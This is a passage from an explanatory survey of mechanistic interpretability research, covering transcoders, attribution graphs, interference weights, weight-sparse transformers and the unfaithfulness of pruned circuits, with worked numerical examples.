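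The autoencoder's errors are more than noise, because they affect something that the later layers use. An older post, *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, compared rebuilt activations with random ones at the same distance from the original. The rebuilt activations disturbed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much. Even a small error wouldn't show that the features mean anything, which is why researchers also compare autoencoders with random baselines.

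### Imitating a layer's computation

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network but not how the next layer transforms them. A transcoder takes the numbers that a perceptron layer receives and predicts the layer's output, again through a small number of active features. Its reconstruction loss is

|perceptron output − transcoder output|²,

usually with a penalty on active features. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through perceptron layers. If attention is held fixed, the direct effect of a feature in one transcoder on a feature in a later one is its activity multiplied by a constant, so researchers can calculate each feature's contribution.

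Olah (2025) writes in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that researchers underestimated how large a change it was to move from autoencoders to transcoders. An autoencoder only has to describe the model's activations, but a transcoder replaces one of the model's computations, and it may get the right answer by a different method than the model uses.

Olah's example is a layer that outputs the absolute value of each number it receives. A transcoder can copy this with two features per number, one for positive values and one for negative values, and it normally learns to. Olah then made 5 per cent of the training examples the same list, three ones followed by zeros. The transcoder learned an additional feature for this list, although the original layer doesn't treat it specially. Memorising the list lowers the sparsity penalty, because one feature can replace three ordinary ones.

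Suppose the memorised feature has the activity ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. For the input (1, 1, 1), the feature correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If the first input falls to 0.9, the original layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the feature gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The transcoder makes each of these outputs depend on all three inputs, unlike the layer it imitates.

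Olah tried penalising differences in how the original layer and its substitute respond to small changes in the input. In this toy example, the penalty removed the memorised feature. A perfect match may not be desirable in a real model, though, because superposition makes a layer respond slightly to unrelated features, and a readable substitute should leave those responses out. Olah describes the work as preliminary.

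### An exact match with an unexplained part

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used a larger substitute, the cross-layer transcoder, to study Anthropic's language models. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the perceptron outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, summed over all layers, and again penalises active features. The aim is to represent a feature once instead of repeating it across layers, which makes circuits shorter and easier to read.

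The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active for each token (a word or part of a word). Its normalised reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent. For a smaller research model with 18 layers, a transcoder with 10 million features had an error of 11.5 per cent. When the researchers used it to replace all the smaller model's perceptron layers, the new model's most likely next token matched the original's only 50 per cent of the time. The test excluded tokens that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher.

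A substitute that often gives a different answer can't explain why the original gave its own. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add whatever the features missed:

perceptron output = sum of feature contributions + error

If a perceptron outputs 10 and the features contribute 7, the error term is 3. The researchers also fix the attention pattern and the scaling of activations at the original model's values for that prompt. The corrected substitute then produces exactly the same output as the original.

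The output would match exactly even if the features contributed nothing, because the error term would then be 10. The match is therefore not evidence that the features are right. The relevant measure is how much of the output the features account for.

The researchers draw the result as an attribution graph, in which arrows connect the words of the prompt to features, features to other features, and features to the output. The graph also includes error terms, which have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, so their causes cannot be traced. In one example graph, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced to the words of the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the traceable share was 37 per cent. The researchers then remove about nine in ten nodes to make the graphs small enough to read, which reduces the behaviour explained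 by about 20 per cent.

Coverage can be much worse on unusual inputs. In one test, a user scrambled the capitalization of a request for malware, and the model refused it. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. This is another example of the problem of shifted inputs, and someone concerned with safety would particularly want an explanation in a case like this.

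The graphs also leave out why the model attends to one word and not another. Given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction depends on the earlier "Sally", but not that attention went there because the word before it was "Aunt". The graph for a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended does not show how the model recognised the correct option.

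### Testing the graphs on the original model

The substitute may work differently from the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by changing features in the original. The graph for 36 + 59 has one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 98 instead of 95 when they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, and 91 when they suppressed those for a number ending in 9. The tens digit stayed the same in both cases, as we would expect if the paths are separate.

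They also ran a broader test on 20 prompts, removing each feature in turn and measuring how the features after it changed. The graph's estimates of influence had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. A correlation of 1 would mean the graph ranked all the effects correctly, and 0 would mean its ranking was no better than random.

The tests were easier to pass than they might seem. The researchers held attention fixed in the original model as well, so they did not test effects that work by changing attention. With attention fixed, a direct connection from one feature to the next is almost certain to pass, because it follows from the weights. The tests are more informative about whether the change then spreads as predicted to other features and the output. In the case studies, the researchers often had to push features to negative values to see a clear effect, although setting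 them to zero would have been a more natural test. They also usually reported results for the range of layers where the effect was largest.

A stricter test is to make the same change in both models and compare everything that happens afterwards. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the differences grew from layer to layer. The direction of the effects became less accurate gradually, but their size could be badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. A graph is therefore better evidence about what happens within a few layers than about a long chain of steps.

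Mislabelled features are a separate source of error. For addition, the researchers could check a feature's response to every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and this check showed numerous mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. For instance, they had labelled a feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 as one for any sum ending in 5. They expect such mistakes to be more common for features with vaguer subjects, such as refusing a request.

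### Two steps rewritten as one

A feature that can write to many layers may also skip steps that the original model takes. Lange and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, using a network they built by hand to compute (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is true. The first layer computes the two XORs, and the second combines them.

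A cross-layer transcoder trained on all 16 possible inputs reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four detected the four combinations of inputs that make the whole expression true, and the other four detected cases in which one of the XORs was false. A graph of this transcoder would show the answer coming directly from the inputs, although in the real network the second layer computes it from the first layer's results.

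A smaller network makes it possible to follow the arithmetic. It has three inputs that are normally 0 or 1, and it works out whether all three are 1:

m = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = ReLU(m + c − 1)

The intermediate result m is 1 if a and b are both 1, and the second layer combines it with c. A cross-layer transcoder can reproduce both results using two features in the first layer:

p = ReLU(a + b + c − 2)

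q = ReLU(a + b − c − 1)

It adds p and q to get m, and uses p alone as the output.

| Inputs (a, b, c) | Original m | Original output | p | q | Substitute's m | Substitute's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any other mix of 0s and 1s | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The original and the substitute agree on all eight normal inputs, but only the original uses m to compute its output. If we set m to zero when all three inputs are 1, the original's output falls from 1 to 0. The substitute's output doesn't depend on m, so a graph of the substitute would predict no change. The last row shows that the two can also disagree when an input takes an unfamiliar value.

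The sparsity penalty favours the shortcut. When all three inputs are 1, a faithful transcoder needs one active feature for m and another for the output, while the shortcut needs only p. The usual penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes, so one feature that writes 1 to each of two layers has a penalty of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41, while two separate features have a total penalty of 2. With N layers, the penalty grows as √N for a single feature and as N for separate features.

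Evidence from real language models is less direct, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers, but in the per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers.

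The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same prediction. When Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT software licence, it predicts "sell" after a list of verbs such as "publish" and "distribute". The per-layer graph includes features for lists of present-tense verbs and features specific to words about selling. Suppressing the verb features changed the prediction to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers made up. The cross-layer graph has no equivalent of these features and makes the prediction look like pure memorisation.

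The intervention is good evidence that the model uses something like the verb features, but it doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right. Lange and colleagues accept that the cross-layer account could be correct in this case. They also say that lookup tables may be impractical in a real model, which has far more than 16 possible inputs.

One reader of the study argued that an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as there are several ways to multiply two numbers. They disagree partly about what an explanation is for. Either method of multiplication would do for predicting outputs, but anyone who wants to change the model by editing an intermediate step needs to know which one it uses.

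Lange and colleagues suggest a separate penalty for what a feature writes to each layer, which would raise the shortcut's penalty in the small example from 1.41 to 2. They had not tested this, but another reader tried it on Qwen 3, a family of open language models, and saw little change in how active features were distributed across layers.

### Connections that exist only because space is short

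An attribution graph describes a model's computation on one prompt. Researchers would prefer a single description that holds for every prompt, and the obvious place to look is the fixed connections between features. These are called virtual weights because they are calculated from the model's actual weights. However, a model that stores more features than it has dimensions will also connect unrelated features.

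In the two-neuron example, the virtual weight from French text to a later feature for legal text is −0.5, although the training data contained no evidence that French text is less likely to be legal. With a third neuron, each feature could have its own direction and this weight would be zero. Researchers call such a connection an interference weight if it doesn't improve the model's predictions.

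Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for interference weights in a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its perceptron layer with a transcoder and calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, that connect tokens, positions, features and outputs. The strongest direct connection from the token "IN" raised the score of "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The connection therefore worsened every prediction it affected during training.

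The researchers used two measures to assess weights. Effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing a weight would change the predicted probabilities. Helpfulness is the average increase in loss when they remove the weight, so it is negative for a harmful weight. They calculated effectiveness for every weight using about 537 million tokens. Helpfulness takes much longer to compute, so they measured it only for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

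A weight's size was a poor guide to its importance. The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective connections from the same token. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights were helpful and easy to understand. Nearly all of the model's most effective weights were helpful, while the moderately effective ones were a mix of helpful and harmful.

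The researchers then removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text.

| Virtual weights removed | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most of the connections evidently matter very little to the model's average performance, but some of the weights removed were helpful rather than interference. In the random sample, 47.6 per cent of weights were helpful on average. If the sample is representative, a model that keeps only 30 per cent of its weights must have lost helpful ones amounting to at least 17.6 per cent of all its weights, or a quarter of those removed. Many of the helpful weights had effects too small to distinguish from zero, but tens of per cent of the sample were still helpful after the researchers excluded these.

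Turner and colleagues also estimate that 2.4 per cent of the weights provide 90 per cent of the total benefit, and that 13.6 per cent provide 99 per cent. When they kept only 1 per cent of the weights, about as many as the original model has parameters, performance was much worse. Keeping 2.4 per cent of the 331 million weights would still leave about 8 million connections to interpret, for a model with a single layer.

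These averages cannot show whether a removed weight matters in rare situations. About 16 million weights had an effectiveness of exactly zero, which can mean that the relevant tokens and features never occurred together in the text used for the measurement. The researchers tested the reduced model on text from the same collection, so its low loss is weak evidence of how it would perform on shifted inputs. The virtual weights also reproduce the original model only when the researchers add back the transcoder's error. They did not score this error or divide it among the weights, so removing interference does not explain it.

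Turner and colleagues conclude that a better way of choosing which weights to remove would not make this description much simpler. They think the complexity comes from the features, and that describing the same model might take far fewer connections if researchers used different features, such as languages or parts of speech instead of individual tokens.

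## Language models trained with almost all connections removed

A full list of connections was too long to read even for an ordinary one-layer model, and many of those connections were interference weights, which existed only because the model was short of space. A more drastic remedy is to forbid most connections during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) does this with small language models. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Leo Gao, who led the work, explains in a short post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that removing weights is a simple way to ensure that each feature interacts with few others and that no interference weights remain. However, it makes the models very expensive to train.

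### How training removes connections

The models are transformers much like GPT-2, usually with eight layers, that predict the next token of Python code. They were trained on about 35 billion tokens of code written by larger OpenAI models. About 10 billion of those tokens were deliberately simple and repetitive, in the hope that clear circuits would appear even in small models.

After each training step, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values in every matrix and sets the others to zero. For example, if a matrix contains 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and may keep two weights, it becomes 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. A deleted weight can come back if a later step makes it large enough. Training starts with every weight in use, and the number kept falls gradually, usually over the first half of the run. The models also keep only the largest quarter of their activations at various points,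 which is a much milder limit.

A full table of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, one for each pair of tokens, is exempt from the sparsity constraint. It adjusts the score of every possible next token according to the current one. The table has about 4.2 million numbers, more than the sparsest models have in nonzero weights. But each number has an obvious meaning, and the table stores which tokens often follow which, so the other weights don't have to.

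The toy example of French text, legal text and recipes shows why a limit on weights should discourage superposition. Storing the three features in two neurons takes five nonzero weights, because legal text and recipes each need a weight to both neurons, while storing them in three neurons takes only three. The limit therefore favours one neuron per feature, provided the model has plenty of neurons. Gao and colleagues found that widening a model without adding nonzero weights improved its predictions and made its circuits smaller. Deleting more weights at a fixed width made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse.

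### Finding the part that performs a task

The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it must judge from a file's name whether the code should open the file for reading or writing. In another, it must add a colon after "while True" but not after "return True".

For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could still do it. They divided the model into very small pieces, called nodes. A node is a neuron, one number in an attention query, key or value, or a place where a layer reads or writes one number of the residual stream (a residual channel). An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A pruning program gives every node an on/off switch and learns the settings that minimise

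task loss + k × number of nodes left on,

where k is a constant. The model's weights stay the same. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data. The usual target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 for the right token. Pruning also rescales and shifts the model's final scores, and Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether that step is justified in general.

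### How the model closes a string

In Python, text that opens with a single or double quote must close with the same kind. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow one by one. The numbers below are labels for neurons and channels.

An opening double quote activates residual channel 207, and an opening single quote activates channel 205. The first two edges connect channel 207 to neuron 863 and channel 205 to neuron 2790 in the first perceptron layer, so neuron 863 detects double quotes and neuron 2790 detects single quotes.

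Both neurons write to the same two channels through four more edges. Channel 985 becomes positive for either kind of quote, so it marks where the string began. Channel 460 becomes positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type of quote.

A later attention head uses channel 985 as its key and channel 460 as its value (two edges). Its query is nearly constant, so it attends to the opening quote from every position. Suppose the query is 2, and the key is 3 at the opening quote and 0 at 50 other positions. Attention is proportional to e^(query × key), which is about 403 at the quote and 1 everywhere else, so the quote gets 403/453, or 89 per cent, of the attention. If the value there is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head outputs about 0.89 for a double quote and −0.89 for a single quote.

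The last edge carries this output to channel 83 at the current position. A positive number there raises the score of a closing double quote, and a negative one raises the score of a closing single quote.

Gao and colleagues tested the claim about the constant query on the whole range of training data. Replacing the query with a fixed number increased the loss by 0.000026 nats per token, while removing the attention output increased it by 0.000147, so the simplification is good but not exact. They also found that, outside the task, channel 83 was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They chose this example because it was clean, and they say other nodes respond to more than one thing.

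### A circuit that predicted the model's mistakes

A simple list in Python ends with one closing bracket, and a list whose last item is another list ends with two. The circuit that predicts which ending is correct uses an average to measure nesting depth. The token for an opening bracket activates three residual channels, and an attention head combines these into one number that is high at every opening bracket. The head's queries are close to zero, so it attends equally to every position so far and writes the average of that number to channel 1249.

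A second head converts the depth measure into a yes-or-no signal. When the measure is low, nearly all the head's attention goes to a "sink", where it has no effect on the output. When the measure is high, the head attends to the text and raises the score of the token for two closing brackets.

This method should fail in predictable ways. Suppose the first head's number is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the second head's threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets averages 0.2 and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so the model answers correctly. But a 20-token nested list with two opening brackets also averages 0.1, so the model will treat it as simple. A comment before the ten-token simple list can cause the opposite mistake. If the comment adds two tokens, one of them an opening bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, which is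 above the threshold.

The unpruned model made both predicted mistakes. It left out a bracket at the end of long nested lists, and this error tracked the activation of channel 1249. Gao and colleagues also show that a comment reading "Don't get distracted:" and ending in an opening bracket made the model close a simple list twice. This is better evidence than a successful ablation, because the researchers predicted the mistakes from the circuit and then observed them on inputs unlike those used for pruning.

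Ordinary models of similar capability also failed on long lists, which Gao and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models. They give no figures and report this only for long lists, not for the misleading comment. The finding shows that a circuit in a constrained model can lead researchers to a real fault in an ordinary one. It is weaker evidence about how the ordinary model counts. Attention always computes a weighted average, so many ways of counting with it will become less reliable as the text gets longer, and a model with a different method might fail on long lists for another reason. A signal inside the ordinary model that faded with length, as channel 1249 does, would be stronger evidence of a shared method.

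### How much the circuits explain

The researchers call a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, only partly interpretable. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name comes up again, a later head uses it to find that place and copies the type from there.

| Circuit | Main components | Edges linking them to the model |
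|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Counting brackets | 6 channels | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |

The last column matters because the researchers hope to read circuits directly from the connections, without choosing a task first. They think this would be possible for the string circuit but difficult for the other two. They also simplified the bracket circuit by hand. A second attention layer appeared to amplify the depth measure, so they removed it and scaled up the original signal instead. On the training data, this kind of replacement raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, compared with 0.004 when they deleted the layer's contribution outright, so most of that contribution was evidently redundant.

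The researchers picked the three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work. The only thing they measured for all 20 tasks was circuit size. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss on the training data.

Part of that difference follows from the constraint, because the main measure of size is the number of edges. If 20 neurons read from 20 channels, an ordinary model has 400 weights between them, while a model that keeps one weight in 100 would have about four if the kept weights were placed at random. The comparison still shows that a few connections are enough for these tasks, but Gao and colleagues call circuit size only a proxy for interpretability.

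The circuits also passed the two standard ablation checks. When the researchers fixed every other node at its average, the circuits still reached the target loss on their tasks, so they were sufficient. Pruning selects circuits that can do this, so the reverse check is more informative. When the researchers ablated each circuit's nodes and left the rest of the model running, performance became much worse, so the circuits were also necessary.

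Fixing nodes at their averages is a fairly lenient test. If an "irrelevant" node is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, its average is 0, so ablation sets it to 0 and doesn't test whether the circuit still works when the node is active. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, gives the node values that it takes on other inputs. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this requirement much harder to meet, and they say their circuits are not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) found that pruning can even produce a circuit that works differently from the full model.

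Causal scrubbing also requires that activations with the same claimed meaning be interchangeable. To test something close to this, the researchers allowed each node in a circuit only two values. Many circuits still worked, but some did not. Channel 1249, for instance, has to distinguish between no list, a simple list and a nested list, so describing when it is active is not enough to explain its role.

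### Reading one weight at a time

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights, mentioned earlier in connection with SoLU, isn't tied to any task. Among weights with a large effect on predictions, 20 to 30 per cent passed in the sparse models, compared with 0 to 3 per cent in ordinary ones. The figure for ordinary models is based on a small group, because very few of their weights had a large effect.

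The fairest comparison is between two models of the same design that Drori trained on simple stories, one sparse and one ordinary. Of all nonzero weights, 9.6 per cent passed reliably in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract of the study, reports higher rates: 17 to 35 per cent for sparse models and 5 to 9 per cent for ordinary ones. These match the results of a single check on new text, while the lower rates require a weight to pass on average across ten further samples. Changing the language model that writes the rules also shifts the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, but the models keep the same ranking.

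The study also says that most of a sparse model's weights have an explanation if we count the zeros. This is true but uninformative, because it would be true of any model with 99 per cent of its weights at zero, even if nobody could interpret the rest.

A neuron's individual weights can show details that its label leaves out. One neuron in Drori's sparse model responds to verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 20 most important input weights, six raise its activation for such verbs, but three lower it for verbs of thought, such as "believed", and seven respond to punctuation.

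The same is true on a smaller scale in the string circuit, where the weights that the circuit uses are clearly easier to describe than some of their neighbours. A rule needs a score of at least 0.75 to pass. The weight from channel 207 to neuron 863 scored 0.99, and the one from channel 205 to neuron 2790 scored 0.98. But each neuron has another input weight whose best rule failed, with scores of 0.00 and 0.34.

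A weight may also fail the test because the rules are too simple. One weight in the string circuit scored −0.98 when a rule could use only the current token, and 0.83 when it could also use tokens up to eight positions back. Rules cannot refer to meaning, such as whether a phrase describes a person, so the true share of interpretable weights may be higher. Even a weight that passes is only partly explained, because the rule describes when the weight matters but not what it computes. All the test text also came from the same source as the text used to write the rules, so the results don't show whether the rules hold for other kinds of text.

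### The price of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same capability, both to train and to run. The equivalent factor was about five for the autoencoder inserted into one layer of Pythia-6.9B.

Much of the problem lies in the hardware. Graphics processors are fast when they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers, but the remaining weights of a sparse model are scattered irregularly. On an Nvidia H100, the units that handle dense blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, and everything else on the chip only about 60 trillion. A program that skips the zeros has to use the slower units. Training also requires computing updates for weights that are currently zero, in case they should become nonzero again. Better software and a way to revive the many neurons that stop responding during training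 would help. But Gao and colleagues argue that even specially designed chips could not make this kind of model as efficient as an ordinary one, because each weight would need its own route from memory.

The researchers also found it difficult to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and the abstract of the 2026 conference version still describes this as a challenge. By comparison, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights.

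### Building a bridge to an ordinary model

Because of this drawback, the circuits are most useful if ordinary models contain something similar. There is some evidence that they do, since sparse and ordinary models tend to predict the same tokens poorly. According to notes from a talk by Gao, the correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, compared with 0.94 for two ordinary models that differ only in their random starting values. But models with different circuits could also have correlated losses, because some tokens, such as a new variable name, are hard to predict by any method.

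Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary one, to connect the two kinds of model more directly. Before every attention and perceptron layer, they added a "bridge", made up of an encoder that translates the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's and a decoder that translates them back. The encoder works like a sparse autoencoder's, except that its features are the residual channels of a working model.

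Besides minimizing the usual prediction loss, training aims to make the translations accurate and to make hybrids of the two models give the same predictions as the ordinary model. A hybrid might run the first three layers of the ordinary model, cross a bridge and finish in the sparse model, or do the reverse. A four-layer model has eight attention and perceptron layers, which allows 256 (2⁸) combinations, but the researchers trained only on hybrids that switch once.

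They then used the sparse model to change the ordinary model's behaviour. They chose a channel that seemed to represent something specific and computed

change in ordinary activations = strength × (target − current activation of the channel) × bridge weights.

Suppose the channel is 2 for a double-quoted string and −2 for a single-quoted one, and the bridge connects it to two of the ordinary model's activations with weights 0.5 and −0.1. Switching from double to single quotes changes the channel by −4. At half strength, the method halves this change to −2 and multiplies it by each weight, so it adds −1 to the first activation and 0.2 to the second.

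In the first experiment, the researchers pushed the quote-type channel towards its value for single quotes while the ordinary model read a double-quoted string. The probability of a closing single quote rose steeply. The second experiment used another sparse model, bridged to the same ordinary model. One of its channels was strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which all end in a colon. The researchers pushed this channel towards its value for "while True" as the ordinary model read code ending in "return True". A colon became more likely, but the effect was weaker than in the first experiment.

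These results show that the bridges can find directions in the ordinary model that affect its output in the expected way, but not that the ordinary model has the same circuit. It could store the type of quote in that direction and use it differently, without a separate quote detector or a head with a constant query. The bridges were also trained to produce activations that the ordinary model could use, so some success was likely. A researcher could look for a similar direction without a sparse model by comparing the ordinary model's average activations on single-quoted and double-quoted strings.

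A stricter test would be to cut one connection in the sparse circuit, predict what should break in the ordinary model, and check that nothing else does. Gao and colleagues call their results preliminary and say only that the behaviour is "consistent with" at least partly successful editing. They tested two hand-picked channels and one four-layer ordinary model.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the ordinary model's own weights instead. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B, and choose these to minimise the average of

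|hW − hAB|²

over typical inputs h, with a limit on the number of nonzero entries. If three inputs all connect to three outputs with a weight of 1, the original matrix has nine connections. One intermediate unit can add up the inputs and pass the sum to the outputs, which takes only six. At the same prediction loss, the method needed less than 1 per cent of the data that transcoders and similar substitutes used, and its circuits generally had fewer active connections. It worked on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters, and on all 48 attention and perceptron matrices of the smallest GPT-2 after some further training.

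This avoids training a sparse model and stays closer to the model people want to understand. But the product only approximates the original weights, so it is another substitute for that model.

### What Gao wants the models for

Rudin advised using the readable model and discarding the black box. In the announcement of the paper, Gao writes that the method will probably never be practical for training the most capable models directly, and that the main goal is instead a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a general theory of cognition. In a post on types of sparsity, Gao calls the need to train a special model a downside, which the researchers accept because it makes the circuits so clean.

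This plan depends on sparse and ordinary models having parts in common. The paper calls it plausible that the same small circuits recur in both kinds of model and at different sizes. If so, researchers could use the sparse models to learn what to look for in ordinary ones. The paper also suggests training a bridged sparse model on one important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal, instead of on everything a large model does. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) likewise proposes extracting sparse circuits from existing models, and acknowledges that large parts of even the sparse models remain uninterpreted.

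Gao's later essay, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, sets a nearer goal of an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model. Gao guesses that the techniques can be extended to existing models, but writes that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits. The paper had described random nodes more favorably, as "somewhat interpretable".

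One reader of the essay doubted that full understanding is possible. The reader argued that answering even one question about a model with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else that could change the answer. For example, the string circuit's four main components have 32 connections that the circuit doesn't use, and someone who wanted to be sure how the model closes strings in unfamiliar code would have to check what those do as well.

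## Circuits that looked right and did not match the model

The circuits in weight-sparse models come from a program that searches for the smallest set of nodes able to perform a task. Because the program selects for small size and low task loss, a circuit with both may still work differently from the full model. In February 2026, Jacob Drori, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined this possibility in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues and then compared the circuits with the models they came from.

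### What replicated

Drori's transformers have two layers and were trained on 2 billion tokens of simple stories. One is an ordinary model with 1.4 million weights. The three sparse ones keep between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 of their weights, leaving 0.5 to 1.3 million.

In the first task, the model should continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In the second, the prompt names two people and the pronoun should refer to the one named first, so "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" continues with "her". In the third, the model chooses between a full stop and a question mark at the end of a sentence.

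On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the ordinary model at the same task loss. On punctuation, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked readable. In the one for "him" and "her", an important node is positive if the first name is female and negative if it is male, and it lowers the score of "him". The node reads from an attention head that attends most strongly to the start of the prompt, where the first name is.

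This sounds like a complete explanation. But Drori had taken these activations from the pruned model, in which only the circuit was running.

### Four differences between circuit and model

Drori first gave the pruning program a nonsense task. The correct next word was "when" after a prompt with a female name and "is" after one with a male name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". The program found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.95 for the "correct" word, out of the whole vocabulary. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so circuit size is somewhat informative, but 30 nodes is still very few for a task the model never learned.

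The circuit also lacks the step that finds the name in the prompt. In the full model, the attention head that matters for "he" and "she" attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit contains none of the head's query or key nodes, so every product of query and key is zero and the head attends equally to all positions. The circuit still works because the value nodes that the program kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole prompt contains little except information about the name. Someone who read this circuit would conclude that the model doesn't need to find the name, although finding it is an important part of what the head does.

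Pruning also changed what some nodes mean. One node in a circuit for "him" and "her" is positive for male names in the full model, but in the pruned model it is negative for female names. This is the mildest of Drori's examples, since the node is higher for male names in both models. Another node in such a circuit, which matches the description of the important node above, shows the gender of the first name in its activation at the last word after pruning. In the full model, its activation there doesn't depend on the first name, so it can't have the same role as in the circuit. A node that detects questions in the punctuation circuit doesn't distinguish them from statements in the full model.

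The last comparison used shifted inputs, as Friedman and colleagues had done with simplified attention layers. Drori pruned a sparse model on prompts in which the two people always had opposite genders. Two rules work equally well there: matching the pronoun to the first person's gender, or choosing the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's. They give different pronouns when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex hugged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her".

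Drori ran the pruning program 100 times with different random starting values, and 77 runs reached the target loss of 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability close to zero on same-gender prompts, so they were following the second rule. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time on these prompts, so it must have relied mainly on the first name. It did slightly better when the genders differed, at 89 per cent, so perhaps it also gave the second name some weight and pruning kept only this minor influence. Runs with identical settings also produced circuits that behaved quite differently, so a researcher who pruned only once could have found either rule.

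### Deletions that cancel out

A researcher who works on parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts, suggested an explanation in the comments on Drori's post. A search over a large network can delete important nodes together when their effects cancel. The remaining nodes then give the right answer, so the deleted ones look irrelevant.

Suppose three nodes determine whether "when mia was at the park," is followed by "she" or "he". A positive total means "she" and a negative one means "he". Node A contributes 2, node B 5 and node C −5.

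| Nodes left on | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | she |
| A | 2 | she |
| A and B | 7 | she |
| A and C | −3 | he |

The pruning program would choose A alone, which gives the same total as the full model. But deleting only B would change the prediction, so B matters. If C contributes −8 on another prompt while A and B stay the same, the full model's total is −1, so it predicts "he", while the circuit with only A still predicts "she".

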